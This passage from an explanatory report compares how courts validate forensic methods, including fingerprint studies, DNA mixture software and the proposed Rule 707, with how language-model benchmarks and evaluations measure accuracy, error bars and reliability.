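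Hicklin and colleagues published a newer study of similar size in 2025, *Accuracy and reproducibility of latent print decisions on comparisons from searches of an automated fingerprint identification system*. They wanted to know whether larger databases, which contain more lookalikes, had made false matches more common. They collected 14,224 answers from 156 examiners on 300 pairs of prints. When the prints came from different people, 0.2% of answers were false identifications and 69.8% were correct exclusions. Another 12.9% were inconclusive, and in 17.2% the examiner judged the latent print too poor to use. When the prints came from the same person, 62.6% of answers were correct identifications, 4.2% were false exclusions, 17.5% were inconclusive, and in 15.8% the examiner judged the latent print too poor to use.

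The false positive rate therefore stayed low, but one participant made most of the false identifications. The average doesn't accurately describe that examiner or the other 155. An average over several language models would have the same problem, so each configured system needs its own error rate, as each examiner ideally would.

### Is "inconclusive" an error?

Both large studies let examiners answer "inconclusive", and the error rate depends heavily on how researchers count those answers. In the 2011 study, examiners gave that answer for 455 of the 4,083 pairs from different people and 1,856 of the 5,969 pairs from the same person. The table applies three counting rules to the same answers.

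| Treatment of inconclusive answers | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the total, but not as errors | 6 of 4,083: 0.15% | 450 of 5,969: 7.5% |
| Leave them out | 6 of 3,628: 0.17% | 450 of 4,113: 10.9% |
| Count them as errors | 461 of 4,083: 11.3% | 2,306 of 5,969: 38.6% |

The first rule rewards evasion, because an examiner who answered "inconclusive" to everything would have an error rate of zero. The third treats an examiner who honestly says that a smudge shows too little the same as one who wrongly declares a match. PCAST used the second, which at least measures something that matters to a jury, namely how often an examiner's definite answers are wrong. But examiners can lower that rate too by answering "inconclusive" on the hard pairs, and they have a reason to do so when they know they are being tested.

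The dispute is sharpest over firearms. PCAST considered only one study properly designed, an Ames Laboratory study in which 218 examiners compared fired cartridge cases. When the cases came from different guns, examiners made 22 false identifications, 1,421 correct eliminations and 735 inconclusive answers. The false positive rate is 1.0% if the inconclusive answers are counted as non-errors, 1.5% if they are excluded, and 35% if they are counted as errors. Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argued that "inconclusive" can be a mistake when the sample contains enough information for a decision. Practitioners reply that some laboratories forbid examiners to eliminate a gun of the same make and model on fine marks alone, and that many of the 735 inconclusive answers therefore followed the rules.

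An inconclusive answer can also be evidence. The Ames examiners gave it for 34% of the comparisons from different guns but only 1% of those from the same gun, so it was about 33 times as common when the guns were different. A jury that treats "inconclusive" as neutral would miss evidence that helps the defence. In the 2011 fingerprint study, inconclusive answers were more common for prints from the same person (31%) than for prints from different people (11%). These ratios depend on the difficulty of the chosen pairs, so a court couldn't simply apply them to a case.

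A language model that may answer "unsure" raises the same problem. Suppose the heart clinic's system receives 100 urgent letters, flags 80, calls 2 routine and marks 18 "unsure". Its miss rate is 2% of all urgent letters, 2.4% if "unsure" answers are excluded, or 20% if they count as misses. If a nurse reads every "unsure" letter the same day, 2% is the fairest figure for missed patients, but the clinic should also account for the nurse's time. If those letters wait for months, the system has failed 20 patients. Testers should therefore say how the workflow handles "unsure" answers, and check that the system gives them about as often in use as it did in the test.

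### What practitioners said to PCAST

Prosecutors and the FBI objected to the 2016 report at once. The National District Attorneys Association complained that PCAST had no forensic practitioners as members and had dismissed decades of research and experience. PCAST invited critics to send any studies it had missed. In an addendum in January 2017, it reported that none of them showed that the methods it had criticized were valid. It also argued that experience can't replace measurement. An examiner who has worked on thousands of cases seldom learns who left the print, so he or she can repeat an error for years without finding out.

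The Department of Justice published a longer reply in January 2021. It denied that comparing patterns by eye is a form of measurement science, that following one fixed set of design rules is the only way to validate it, and that only black-box studies can establish error rates. These objections have some merit. An average over 169 volunteers may not describe the examiner who is testifying, and the studies left out a step that real laboratories use, in which a second examiner verifies an identification. But the department's position gives a jury little to use instead. An imperfect average is better than assuming that errors never happen, and researchers can measure how much verification helps by including it in a test.

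The studies could also overstate examiners' accuracy, because the examiners knew they were being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center has addressed this since 2015 by slipping test cases into its examiners' ordinary work. Such blind testing is much easier to arrange for software than for people, which is a reason to hold software to a higher standard.

Most courts have continued to admit fingerprint and firearms evidence since 2016, though some limit what the examiner may say. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), the Supreme Court of Maryland ruled that a firearms examiner should not have told a jury, without qualification, that bullets came from the defendant's revolver. One of the majority's concerns was the treatment of inconclusive answers. The examiner could still have testified that the marks were consistent with that gun. Courts can thus limit a claim to what the evidence supports,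 as the FDA does when it narrows a device's intended use.

### Machine output without an expert

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on software to reach an opinion, but it's unclear whether the rule applies when no expert testifies. Furman's example is a facial recognition match presented by someone who "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. The defence can't cross-examine the software, and it can't usefully question that witness about the error rate.

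The advisory committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. It voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Department of Justice opposed, according to the law firm Proskauer. Under the draft, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if it would count as expert testimony coming from a witness. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales.

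The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 wanted revisions and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often works like expert testimony. The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, accepted that a rule on machine learning might be needed but warned, by Proskauer's account, that this one could cover location data and surveillance footage that courts admit routinely. The Washington Legal Foundation objected in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would encourage unreliable evidence. Several commenters similarly feared that a rule about AI evidence without an expert would lead lawyers to leave the expert out. Others worried that a party with little money might be unable to hire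 anyone to analyse a complex system.

The Department of Justice said that the problem hadn't yet appeared in court and that judges could already demand an expert. But Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee in May that defenders were already seeing such evidence. Owens gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that police use to copy the contents of phones. A plain copy may not need an expert. If someone then feeds the messages to an AI tool that infers who was working with whom, the tool is doing an analyst's job, and Owens thought it should have to meet the same standard as an analyst.

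On 7 May 2026 the committee settled on a revised draft for further study. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and states the four requirements. The party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

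The draft's explanatory note comes close to PCAST's two-part test. A judge would consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to those of the case. The judge would also ask whether anyone independent of the developer has tested it, and whether the other side has had enough information about how it works. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually find that its reliability hasn't been shown. But the party offering it could overcome this by having an expert describe the training and by producing validation studies that show a low error rate.

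A language model might qualify on those terms without producing identical outputs each time. The note's questions cover what records the system keeps and whether its output "can be reproduced or audited", and a complete log would allow an audit even if a second run gave different words. A study on similar cases with known answers would be harder to provide. Testing the phone-message tool would require many sets of messages from investigations where it is known who worked with whom, and few such sets exist.

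The committee did not ask its parent body, the Standing Committee, to approve Rule 707 at the latter's meeting on 3 and 4 June 2026. The rule stayed with the drafters, who planned to hear from technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn. They met in Boston on 15 October. According to a commentator's account, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, where employees of OpenAI and Meta said that people can't reliably detect good ones. A separate draft, Rule 901(c), deals with deepfakes and whether a recording is genuine, while Rule 707 covers output that everyone agrees came from a machine.

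The meeting did not produce a rule that courts can use. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the rulemaking has stalled amid objections from lawyers and judges. The revised Rule 707 would need another round of public comment before going forward, and in May Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

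Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, regards the original proposal as dead and has suggested another way to close the gap. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely bars a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. If a person had told the officer this, the testimony would be hearsay, which courts generally exclude. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, which would exclude the officer's testimony and be simpler than a new reliability test. The committee had doubted that hearsay law fits, because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine a program. Hearsay law also has many exceptions, such as the one for routine business records, and a court might admit a model's output under one of them without anyone having measured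 how often the model is wrong.

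## How did DNA software with random variation come to be accepted as evidence?

American courts already admit results from DNA software that uses random sampling and so rarely gives exactly the same number twice on the same data. Crime laboratories use these programs, which include STRmix and TrueAllele, to estimate how strongly a sample containing several people's DNA points to a particular person, a technique called probabilistic genotyping. They are the closest precedent for using a nondeterministic model in a high-stakes task, although a language model's randomness is of a different kind.

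### DNA from several people at once

Forensic laboratories measure about 20 places in the genome, called loci, where a short piece of DNA repeats. The number of repeats varies from person to person, and geneticists call each version an allele. A person normally has two alleles at each locus, one from each parent. An instrument draws each allele as a peak on a chart, and more DNA makes a taller peak.

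An analyst can compare a sample from one person with a suspect's profile by eye. DNA from a gun that several people have handled is much harder to interpret. Sutton (2021) explains in *United States v. Gissantaner*, a federal appeals court opinion, that five alleles at one locus could come from three people or four. People share alleles, some alleles don't show up when there is very little DNA, and the laboratory's copying process adds small false peaks next to real ones. Analysts used to settle such questions by judgement, and what they knew about the suspect could influence them.

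The newer programs instead calculate a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA result if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same result if an unknown person did instead.

A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed DNA, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Suppose one person left a sample with alleles 12 and 13 at some locus, and each makes up 10% of the alleles at that locus in the population. If the suspect has both alleles and left the DNA, the probability of this result is 1. The probability that a random person has that pair is 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50. Analysts can multiply the ratios from different loci, and five loci like this one would give a ratio of about 312 million.

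Now suppose two people left the sample, and it contains alleles 12, 13, 14 and 15, each with a frequency of 10%. If the suspect is one of the two, the other must have 14 and 15, and the probability that a person has that pair is 0.02. If both are unknown, there are six ways to divide the alleles between them, each with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02. These add up to 0.0024, so the ratio is only about 8.

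The program can recover some of the lost information from peak heights. If the peaks for 12 and 13 are much taller than the others, the same person probably left both. The program weights each of the six divisions by how well that division explains the heights. If 90% of the weight goes to the division in which the larger contributor has 12 and 13, the ratio for the suspect being that contributor is 0.9 × 0.02 ÷ 0.0004 = 45.

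The odds that the suspect left the DNA depend on both the ratio and how many other people could have left it, so a ratio of 1,000 doesn't mean odds of 1,000 to 1. If the suspect is one of 10,000 people who could equally well have left it, the odds against the suspect being the source start at 9,999 to 1, and a ratio of 1,000 reduces them to about 10 to 1.

### Why the programs draw at random

A real mixture may involve four people and 20 loci, and the program must also estimate how much DNA each person left and how badly it has degraded. *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin et al., 2014) reports that TrueAllele's model has hundreds of variables, too many for the program to try every combination.

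STRmix and TrueAllele therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method of repeated random sampling. In the usual version, the program starts with a guess about who has which alleles and how much DNA each person left, and calculates the peaks that guess would produce. It then changes the guess slightly at random. If the new guess explains the real peaks better, the program keeps it. If the new guess explains them half as well, the program still keeps it half the time, so that it doesn't get stuck on the first decent answer. After many thousands of steps, the program discards the early ones and weights each combination by the share of the remaining steps in which it came up.

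A different sequence of random draws gives slightly different weights. In the example, the first run might give a weight of 0.90 and a ratio of 45, and the second a weight of 0.88 and a ratio of 44. The program multiplies the ratios across the loci, which combines these small differences, though some cancel out. Laboratories could avoid random sampling with some statistical models, but courts have not insisted that they do. *Computational aspects of DNA mixture analysis* (2013) describes exact calculations for up to six unknown contributors.

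### How much the answers vary

*A collaborative study on the precision of the Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* (Riman, Bright and colleagues, 2024) measured how much variation the random draws contribute. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the FBI, and the New Zealand government institute behind STRmix ran the same input files with the same software version and settings, changing only the computer and the random seed. Changing the computer added no variation, whereas a change of processor can alter a language model's answers.

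Perlin and colleagues ran TrueAllele twice on 101 matches and found that the likelihood ratio had a standard deviation of 0.305 on a log10 scale, or a factor of about 2. Likelihood ratios from two STRmix runs on the same data usually differ by less than a factor of ten. A factor of 2 hardly matters if the ratio is in the trillions, but a ratio of 1.5 could become 0.75 and favour the other side. A laboratory can deal with this by treating ratios close to 1 as uninformative.

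Larger differences can arise when the sampling stops before it has found the best explanations. *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence* used samples from real cases, and STRmix returned a ratio of zero for 17% of the mixtures with an estimated two contributors and 9% of those with three. Either an allele in the person's profile was missing from the mixture, or the sampling had failed to find the right combination. Because the program multiplies the ratios for all the loci together, a zero at one locus makes the overall ratio zero, regardless of the results at the others. An analyst who gets a zero should find out why before reporting an exclusion.

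Analysts' decisions can change the result far more than the random draws do. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* describes an exercise in which laboratories using a program called LRmix reported ratios from 2,600 to 320 trillion for the same mixture. The review attributes the spread mainly to human choices, such as the assumed chance that an allele fails to show up. Among STRmix users, too, disagreement about the number of contributors has changed the ratio more than the random sampling did.

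### What a laboratory has to test

DNA programs are validated in two stages. The developer usually does the first, developmental validation, to show how the program performs on a wide range of samples. Each laboratory then does internal validation, testing its own copy with its own instruments and procedures. An FBI-sponsored working group issued guidelines for both stages in 2015, and a national standard followed in 2020.

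Testers mix DNA from volunteers in chosen proportions, so they know who contributed without relying on an expert panel. They count false exclusions, where a real contributor gets a likelihood ratio below 1, and false inclusions, where someone else gets a ratio above 1. In a study cited in *Gissantaner*, STRmix was compared against 300,000 people who weren't in the mixtures, and it correctly excluded them in about 99% of comparisons. Most of the false inclusions had low ratios.

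Testers can also check whether the ratios are the right size. If a program calculates them correctly, the average ratio for people who did not contribute is 1, because the ratio divides by the probability of each result for a non-contributor, and averaging over non-contributors multiplies by that same probability. At most one non-contributor in 1,000 can therefore have a ratio of 1,000 or more, or the average would exceed 1. If testers compared 300,000 non-contributors and found 3,000 with ratios that high, instead of at most about 300, the program would be exaggerating the evidence, even if its overall rate of false inclusions looked low.

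The tests must also show where the program stops being useful. *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software* covers more than 280 known mixtures of two to five people, with five repeat runs to measure precision. When Signature Science (2025), a private laboratory, validated a new version of STRmix, it added degraded samples and comparisons with contributors' relatives, who share many of their alleles. It used the results to write rules about which samples its analysts should not compare. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* reports that 31 laboratories pooled their internal validations of STRmix, which covered 2,825 mixtures.

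### Two programs and one plastic bag

In a federal drug case in California, the defence asked for DNA tests on a plastic bag that had held drugs. STRmix found the DNA results 24 times more probable if the defendant had not contributed than if he had. TrueAllele put the figure between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. Thompson, who had advised the prosecution, called the results strikingly different in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023). Both results favoured the defendant, but a jury might treat 24 as a hint and a million as nearly conclusive. The prosecution tried to exclude the DNA evidence, and the case ended without a ruling or a trial.

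Kalafut, Curran and colleagues, including STRmix's creator, John Buckleton, replied in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023) that the two programs had received different data. Analysts discard peaks below a set height because small ones may be noise. The threshold was 40 units for STRmix and about 10 for TrueAllele. When Kalafut and colleagues reran STRmix with a threshold of 25, the ratio against the defendant having contributed rose to about 125,000, which reduced the gap with TrueAllele from at least 50,000-fold to about 13-fold. When they lowered the threshold to 10 and assumed a third contributor, for whom they saw no evidence, the ratio fell to 4.

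The reply explains the disagreement well, but it also shows how much the result depends on the settings. Thompson recommends that analysts repeat weak cases with other thresholds and report any large change. Kalafut and colleagues object that this would produce several ratios with no way to choose between them, and would tempt people to pick the one they like. Laboratories set the threshold during validation so that nobody can adjust it to suit a case. A laboratory could address both concerns by deciding in advance which alternative settings to run and always reporting all the results.

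TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics (2023), argued that both programs were right, and that STRmix had used only about 10% of the data. Each program may have calculated correctly from the data it received, but a jury still wouldn't know how strong the evidence is. Thompson and the STRmix group agree that the way to find out is to test the programs on samples of known origin. Thompson adds that the samples should closely resemble the evidence.

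### Gissantaner, Pickett and the source code

Police found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate, and prosecutors charged Gissantaner, who had a felony conviction, with possessing it. A Michigan police laboratory concluded that three people's DNA was on the gun. The smallest share, 7%, amounted to eight or nine cells. STRmix linked that share to Gissantaner with a likelihood ratio of 49 million.

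The trial judge excluded this evidence, partly because the laboratory's summary of its internal validation left out mixtures with such a small contributor, and the extra data it supplied later lacked false-positive rates for them. In March 2021 the Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed the decision. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had examined STRmix, more than 45 American laboratories used it, and the Michigan laboratory had tested mixtures with contributors as small as 3.2%. Sutton wrote that the defence could raise any remaining gaps in cross-examination.

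Those gaps concerned the most relevant error rate, the one for traces as small as the one on the gun. In 2016, PCAST had accepted such software only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Later tests included much smaller shares, so the court had grounds for admitting the result, but it could have asked for the missing rates first. Even a perfect ratio couldn't show how the cells got onto the gun. Sutton mentions that Gissantaner might have passed them to the roommate in a handshake.

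A month earlier, in *State v. Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division had considered whether defendants may inspect a program's source code. TrueAllele had linked Corey Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask after a fatal shooting. The court ordered that the defense be given access to the code, under a protective order that would keep it from competitors. To get access, a defendant must show a particular need for it. The trial judge then weighs the reasons for the request, how specific it is, how to protect the company's secrets, and anything else unique to the case.

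The New Jersey judges worried about verification, since a sound method is no use if the code carries it out wrongly. They cited errors that outside reviewers had found in a breathalyser and in New York City's own DNA program. They also cited STRmix, whose developers (2021) replied that some of the information about it was incorrect. Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that testing had exposed the fault in New York's program and that reviewers had only confirmed it in the code (Forensic Magazine, *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*). Testing will catch a fault that affects many samples, but someone reading the code may spot one that affects a rare combination nobody has tested.

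In March 2026 another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled in *United States v. Anderson* that TrueAllele was reliable enough for trial without disclosure of its source code (Bove, 2026). The defence had been given better access than customers of most commercial software get. It had received the algorithm, a log of code changes, use of a computer running TrueAllele and about 27,000 DNA profiles to test it on.

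The *Anderson* court was less careful with numbers. It accepted that five other programs had produced ratios similar to TrueAllele's 11.5 trillion. TrueAllele's inventor, Mark Perlin, lists them in Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, and they range from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion. All five implicate the defendant, but the highest is ten billion times the lowest. The court also cited an estimated error rate of one in 146 trillion. Nobody could have observed such a rate, so it must come from a statistical model, and it can't account for handling errors such as a mislabelled tube. The 0.005% false-positive rate in a Virginia study, by contrast, came from actual comparisons.

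### What NIST could not assess

NIST reviewed the scientific basis of these methods in a 2021 draft. After 63 sets of comments, the final version, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2024), kept one of the draft's main findings, that there is too little public data for an external and independent assessment of reliability. This doesn't mean that the programs are unreliable. Laboratories have run thousands of tests, but outsiders often see only a summary, so they can't check which kinds of mixture caused the errors.

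In 2024 the Ninth Circuit relied heavily on the draft when it held that a trial judge's failure to hold a hearing on STRmix was not harmless error. The *Anderson* court gave the draft's finding less weight because other scientists had peer-reviewed eight of TrueAllele's 42 validation studies. Perlin had helped write seven of those eight. Peer reviewers can judge a study's design, but they don't usually rerun its samples.

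Some public data exist. Riman, Iyer and Vallone used 428 mixtures from an open collection, PROVEDIt, to compare STRmix with the open-source program EuroForMix in *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*. They treat the software as one part of a system that also includes the laboratory's measurements and settings, much as a language model is one part of a workflow.

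### How much of this applies to a language model?

The heart clinic could copy several of these practices. It could report how much the model's results vary over repeated runs, and send any kind of letter it hasn't tested, such as handwritten ones, to a nurse instead of the model. For some tasks, it could create cases with known answers by inserting a particular blood pressure into a letter and checking whether the model copies it correctly. Judgments of urgency are harder to test because the clinic still needs cardiologists to supply the answers.

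STRmix and a language model use random sampling for different purposes. STRmix samples at random to approximate one number, which its statistical model defines exactly. A longer run brings the result closer to that number, and the explicit model lets testers check whether ratios of 1,000 occur as rarely as they should. If a language model labels a letter urgent in 70 runs out of 100, more runs will measure that 70% more precisely, but they won't show whether such letters are urgent 70% of the time. To find out, the clinic would have to check the cardiologists' verdicts on many such letters.

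DNA programs also have a much narrower range of inputs than a model that reads referral letters. Every sample is a set of peaks at the same loci, and laboratories can systematically vary the number of contributors, their proportions and the amount of DNA. There is no comparable list of the ways referral letters can differ. A laboratory can exclude samples with more than four contributors, though it has to estimate the number, whereas the clinic may not recognise an unusual letter until the model has misread it.

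Courts know which version of a DNA program produced a result. In *State v. Caneiro*, a New Jersey murder case, the State told the court that one laboratory had separately validated three versions of STRmix, and the judge's order (Lemieux, 2025) names the two versions at issue. *Regression test of various versions of STRmix* (Bright, Morawitz and colleagues, 2022) compared versions spanning seven years and found very similar likelihood ratios for true contributors, because the core of the program had stayed the same. A supplier may change a language model without telling the clinic that rents it, and the new version may share little with the one the clinic tested.

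## What do current evaluations of language models establish?

A crime laboratory that buys STRmix has to test its own copy before using it on a case, but a clinic or bank considering a language model usually starts with a score that someone else has published. That score normally comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score supports a narrower claim than most buyers have in mind.

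### How a benchmark produces a score

MedQA is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. To test a model on it, an evaluator writes a prompt that tells the model to end with the letter of its answer, then sends it each question, often only once. A short program picks out the letter and compares it with the answer key, and the evaluator reports the share of correct answers. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies from ten jurisdictions, published a guide to this kind of testing, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Under the guide, before doing any of this, the evaluator should decide what the evaluation is for and define exactly what it is supposed to measure.

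Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 such questions right. This shows how one version of the model, with one prompt and one set of settings, did on those questions in one run. Anyone applying the result to the heart clinic has to assume that the model would do as well on other questions of the same kind, that it hadn't seen the answers in training, that exam questions measure the skill the clinic needs, and that the clinic's prompt and documents work as well as the evaluator's. The score is therefore decent evidence of general capability, weak evidence of task performance and no evidence of workflow benefit.

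Benchmarks are still useful for drawing up a shortlist, because they cost little to run and anyone can put the same questions to rival models. But a model's place on the shortlist doesn't validate it for the buyer's workflow.

### Does the benchmark measure what its name suggests?

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Each benchmark went to one of 29 expert reviewers, who recorded how its creators defined the ability being tested, chose the tasks, scored the answers and justified their conclusions. Nearly every benchmark had a weakness in at least one of these areas.

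About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure, and 32% compared the models with people. The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it may not describe the newest tests well.

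These faults can change what a score means. One of the examples in the review is AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without a calculator. The people who set it choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones. A bank that wants a model to add up a company's accounts should care about that. In medicine, Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025), in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, cite a study in which models that did well on MedQA had serious difficulty with simulated clinical exams of the kind medical students take. (All three worked at the FDA, though Sidulova has since left.)

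The answer key can also be wrong. τ-bench, a widely used test in which a model acts as a customer service agent, had errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. When researchers at Princeton kept only the other 26 tasks, all the models' measured accuracy rose. The research group Epoch AI reviews benchmarks for faults like these. In one batch in October, it verified one benchmark, found three flawed and had too little public information to judge four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Errors in the key matter most when the best models all score close to the maximum. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that scores 98% has probably learned some of the mistakes.

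### Memorised answers

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training text, can inflate a score even if nobody cheats. Bean and colleagues point out that when a field spends years improving one score, it tends to keep the techniques that suit that test.

Researchers can look for contamination by writing new questions that resemble the old ones. According to Bean and colleagues, models did significantly worse on new problems similar to those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Garcia and colleagues cite a 2024 study that altered HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and found that the scores of 51 models fell by an average of 39.4%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the new problems were harder, which is difficult to rule out with this method. Even so, the drop is large for a change that a competent programmer should mostly be able to handle.

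NIST has started a testing programme that uses data the models can't have seen in training, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A clinic can test models on its own recent letters, but a supplier that trains on customers' data may then train on those letters, so the contract should forbid this.

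### A score for somebody else's configuration

A published score measures a particular combination of model, prompt, tools and settings. Evaluators often try several prompts to find a model's best performance, a practice the network's guide calls capability elicitation. This is the right approach for finding out whether a model could ever help with a cyberattack. But a clinic needs to know how well the model performs with the clinic's own prompt, and the guide advises evaluators to match real conditions as far as is practical.

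*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of AI agents, and decisions about whether to deploy them, vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the software environment and the choice of judge. A buyer who can't reproduce the published configuration should treat the published score as a reason to run their own test rather than as a substitute for it.

### What error bars cover

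Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to calculate them. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from an imaginary, much larger collection of similar questions. If the model gets a share s of n questions right, the standard error is

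√(s × (1 − s) ÷ n),

and the 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of s.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 250 problems, each in ten languages. A model that can't solve a problem in French will probably fail in German too, so the 2,500 questions provide much less information than 2,500 independent ones would. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how strongly the scores within each group are correlated. On MGSM this nearly doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. On DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, it tripled. Since the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, DROP was about as informative as a test with a ninth as many independent questions. The heart clinic should do the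 same calculation if its 1,000 test letters come from only 40 doctors.

A model's score varies both because the evaluator could have drawn other questions and because the model could have answered the same questions differently. Averaging several runs per question reduces only the second source of variation. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. On 1,000 such questions, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with one run per question and 1.1 with four, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.9.

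Evaluators can instead remove most of the variation between runs by setting the temperature to zero, but Miller advises against this unless the model will also run at zero in use. In the same example, the model would always get a question right if it previously had a 60% chance of answering correctly, and always get it wrong if it had a 40% chance. The variation between runs becomes variation between questions, so the standard error stays at 1.6 points however often the evaluator repeats the test.

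Comparisons between two systems are more precise if both answer the same questions. Suppose one system sorts 900 of 1,000 letters correctly and another sorts 920. If they sorted different letters, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points, and a gap of 2 points could easily be chance. But if they sorted the same letters and differed on only 40, with the second system right on 30 of those and the first on 10, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, and the second system would almost certainly be better. These calculations are standard, but evaluators often skip them. *evalci* (2026), which describes free software for them, notes that one model's score can change between two tests by more than the reported gap between two models.

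### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

NIST published two documents on these problems in early 2026. The first, a draft called AI 800-2, describes voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft in January, says that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective and recommends them mainly where time, expertise or money is short.

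The second, AI 800-3, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that a single percentage conflates. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider class of similar questions. If an evaluator runs the same 200 questions a thousand times, the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy almost disappears, but the uncertainty about generalized accuracy remains because there are still only 200 questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, adds that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer can then truthfully advertise a difference in benchmark accuracy that gives a buyer little reason to prefer its model.

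NIST tested its methods on 22 models and three benchmarks. It used both simple averages and generalized linear mixed models, which are standard in other sciences. In a simple version of a mixed model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from every model's answers. Mixed models give narrower intervals than simple averages from the same data, but they require more assumptions about question difficulty.

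The method can also separate inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. The models averaged about 83% both on a set of word problems about small tables and on a set of logical arguments to check. A model tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but its answers to the same argument question varied more. Voting over several runs might therefore help the clinic with the second kind of task but hardly at all with the first. NIST also found that the difficulty question-writers had assigned to science questions was only weakly related to how difficult they were for the models, which is a further reason not to assume that what is hard for a doctor is hard for a model.

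Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark, so a set of exam questions still can't stand in for referral letters.

### One success in k runs, or k successes

Two metrics with confusingly similar names deal with repeated runs. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p each time, then over k independent runs

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance of at least one success, and

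pass^k = pᵏ, the chance that every run succeeds.

Evaluators calculate these for each task and then average them over the tasks. In the table, the first system succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while the second always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

| Runs (k) | First system: pass@k | First system: pass^k | Second system: pass@k | Second system: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
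| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 73% | 90% | 90% |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 43% | 90% | 90% |

Programmers made pass@k popular, and it suits their work. If a model writes eight versions of a program and automatic tests can pick out one that works, the failed versions waste only computing time. The clinic has no automatic test that identifies the right answer about a letter, so a high pass@8 would not reassure it. A developer who reports only pass@k for a task like that hasn't shown how the model would perform in the customer's workflow.

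Pass^k suits work in which the same request recurs and each answer takes effect. τ-bench introduced the metric in 2024 and reported that GPT-4o succeeded on about 60% of retail customer service tasks in a single run, but on fewer than 25% in all eight runs. An average success rate won't reveal that an airline's agent refunds one passenger and refuses the next in identical circumstances. The average is enough for a series of different cases, since either system in the table has the same 43% chance of getting eight randomly chosen tasks all right.

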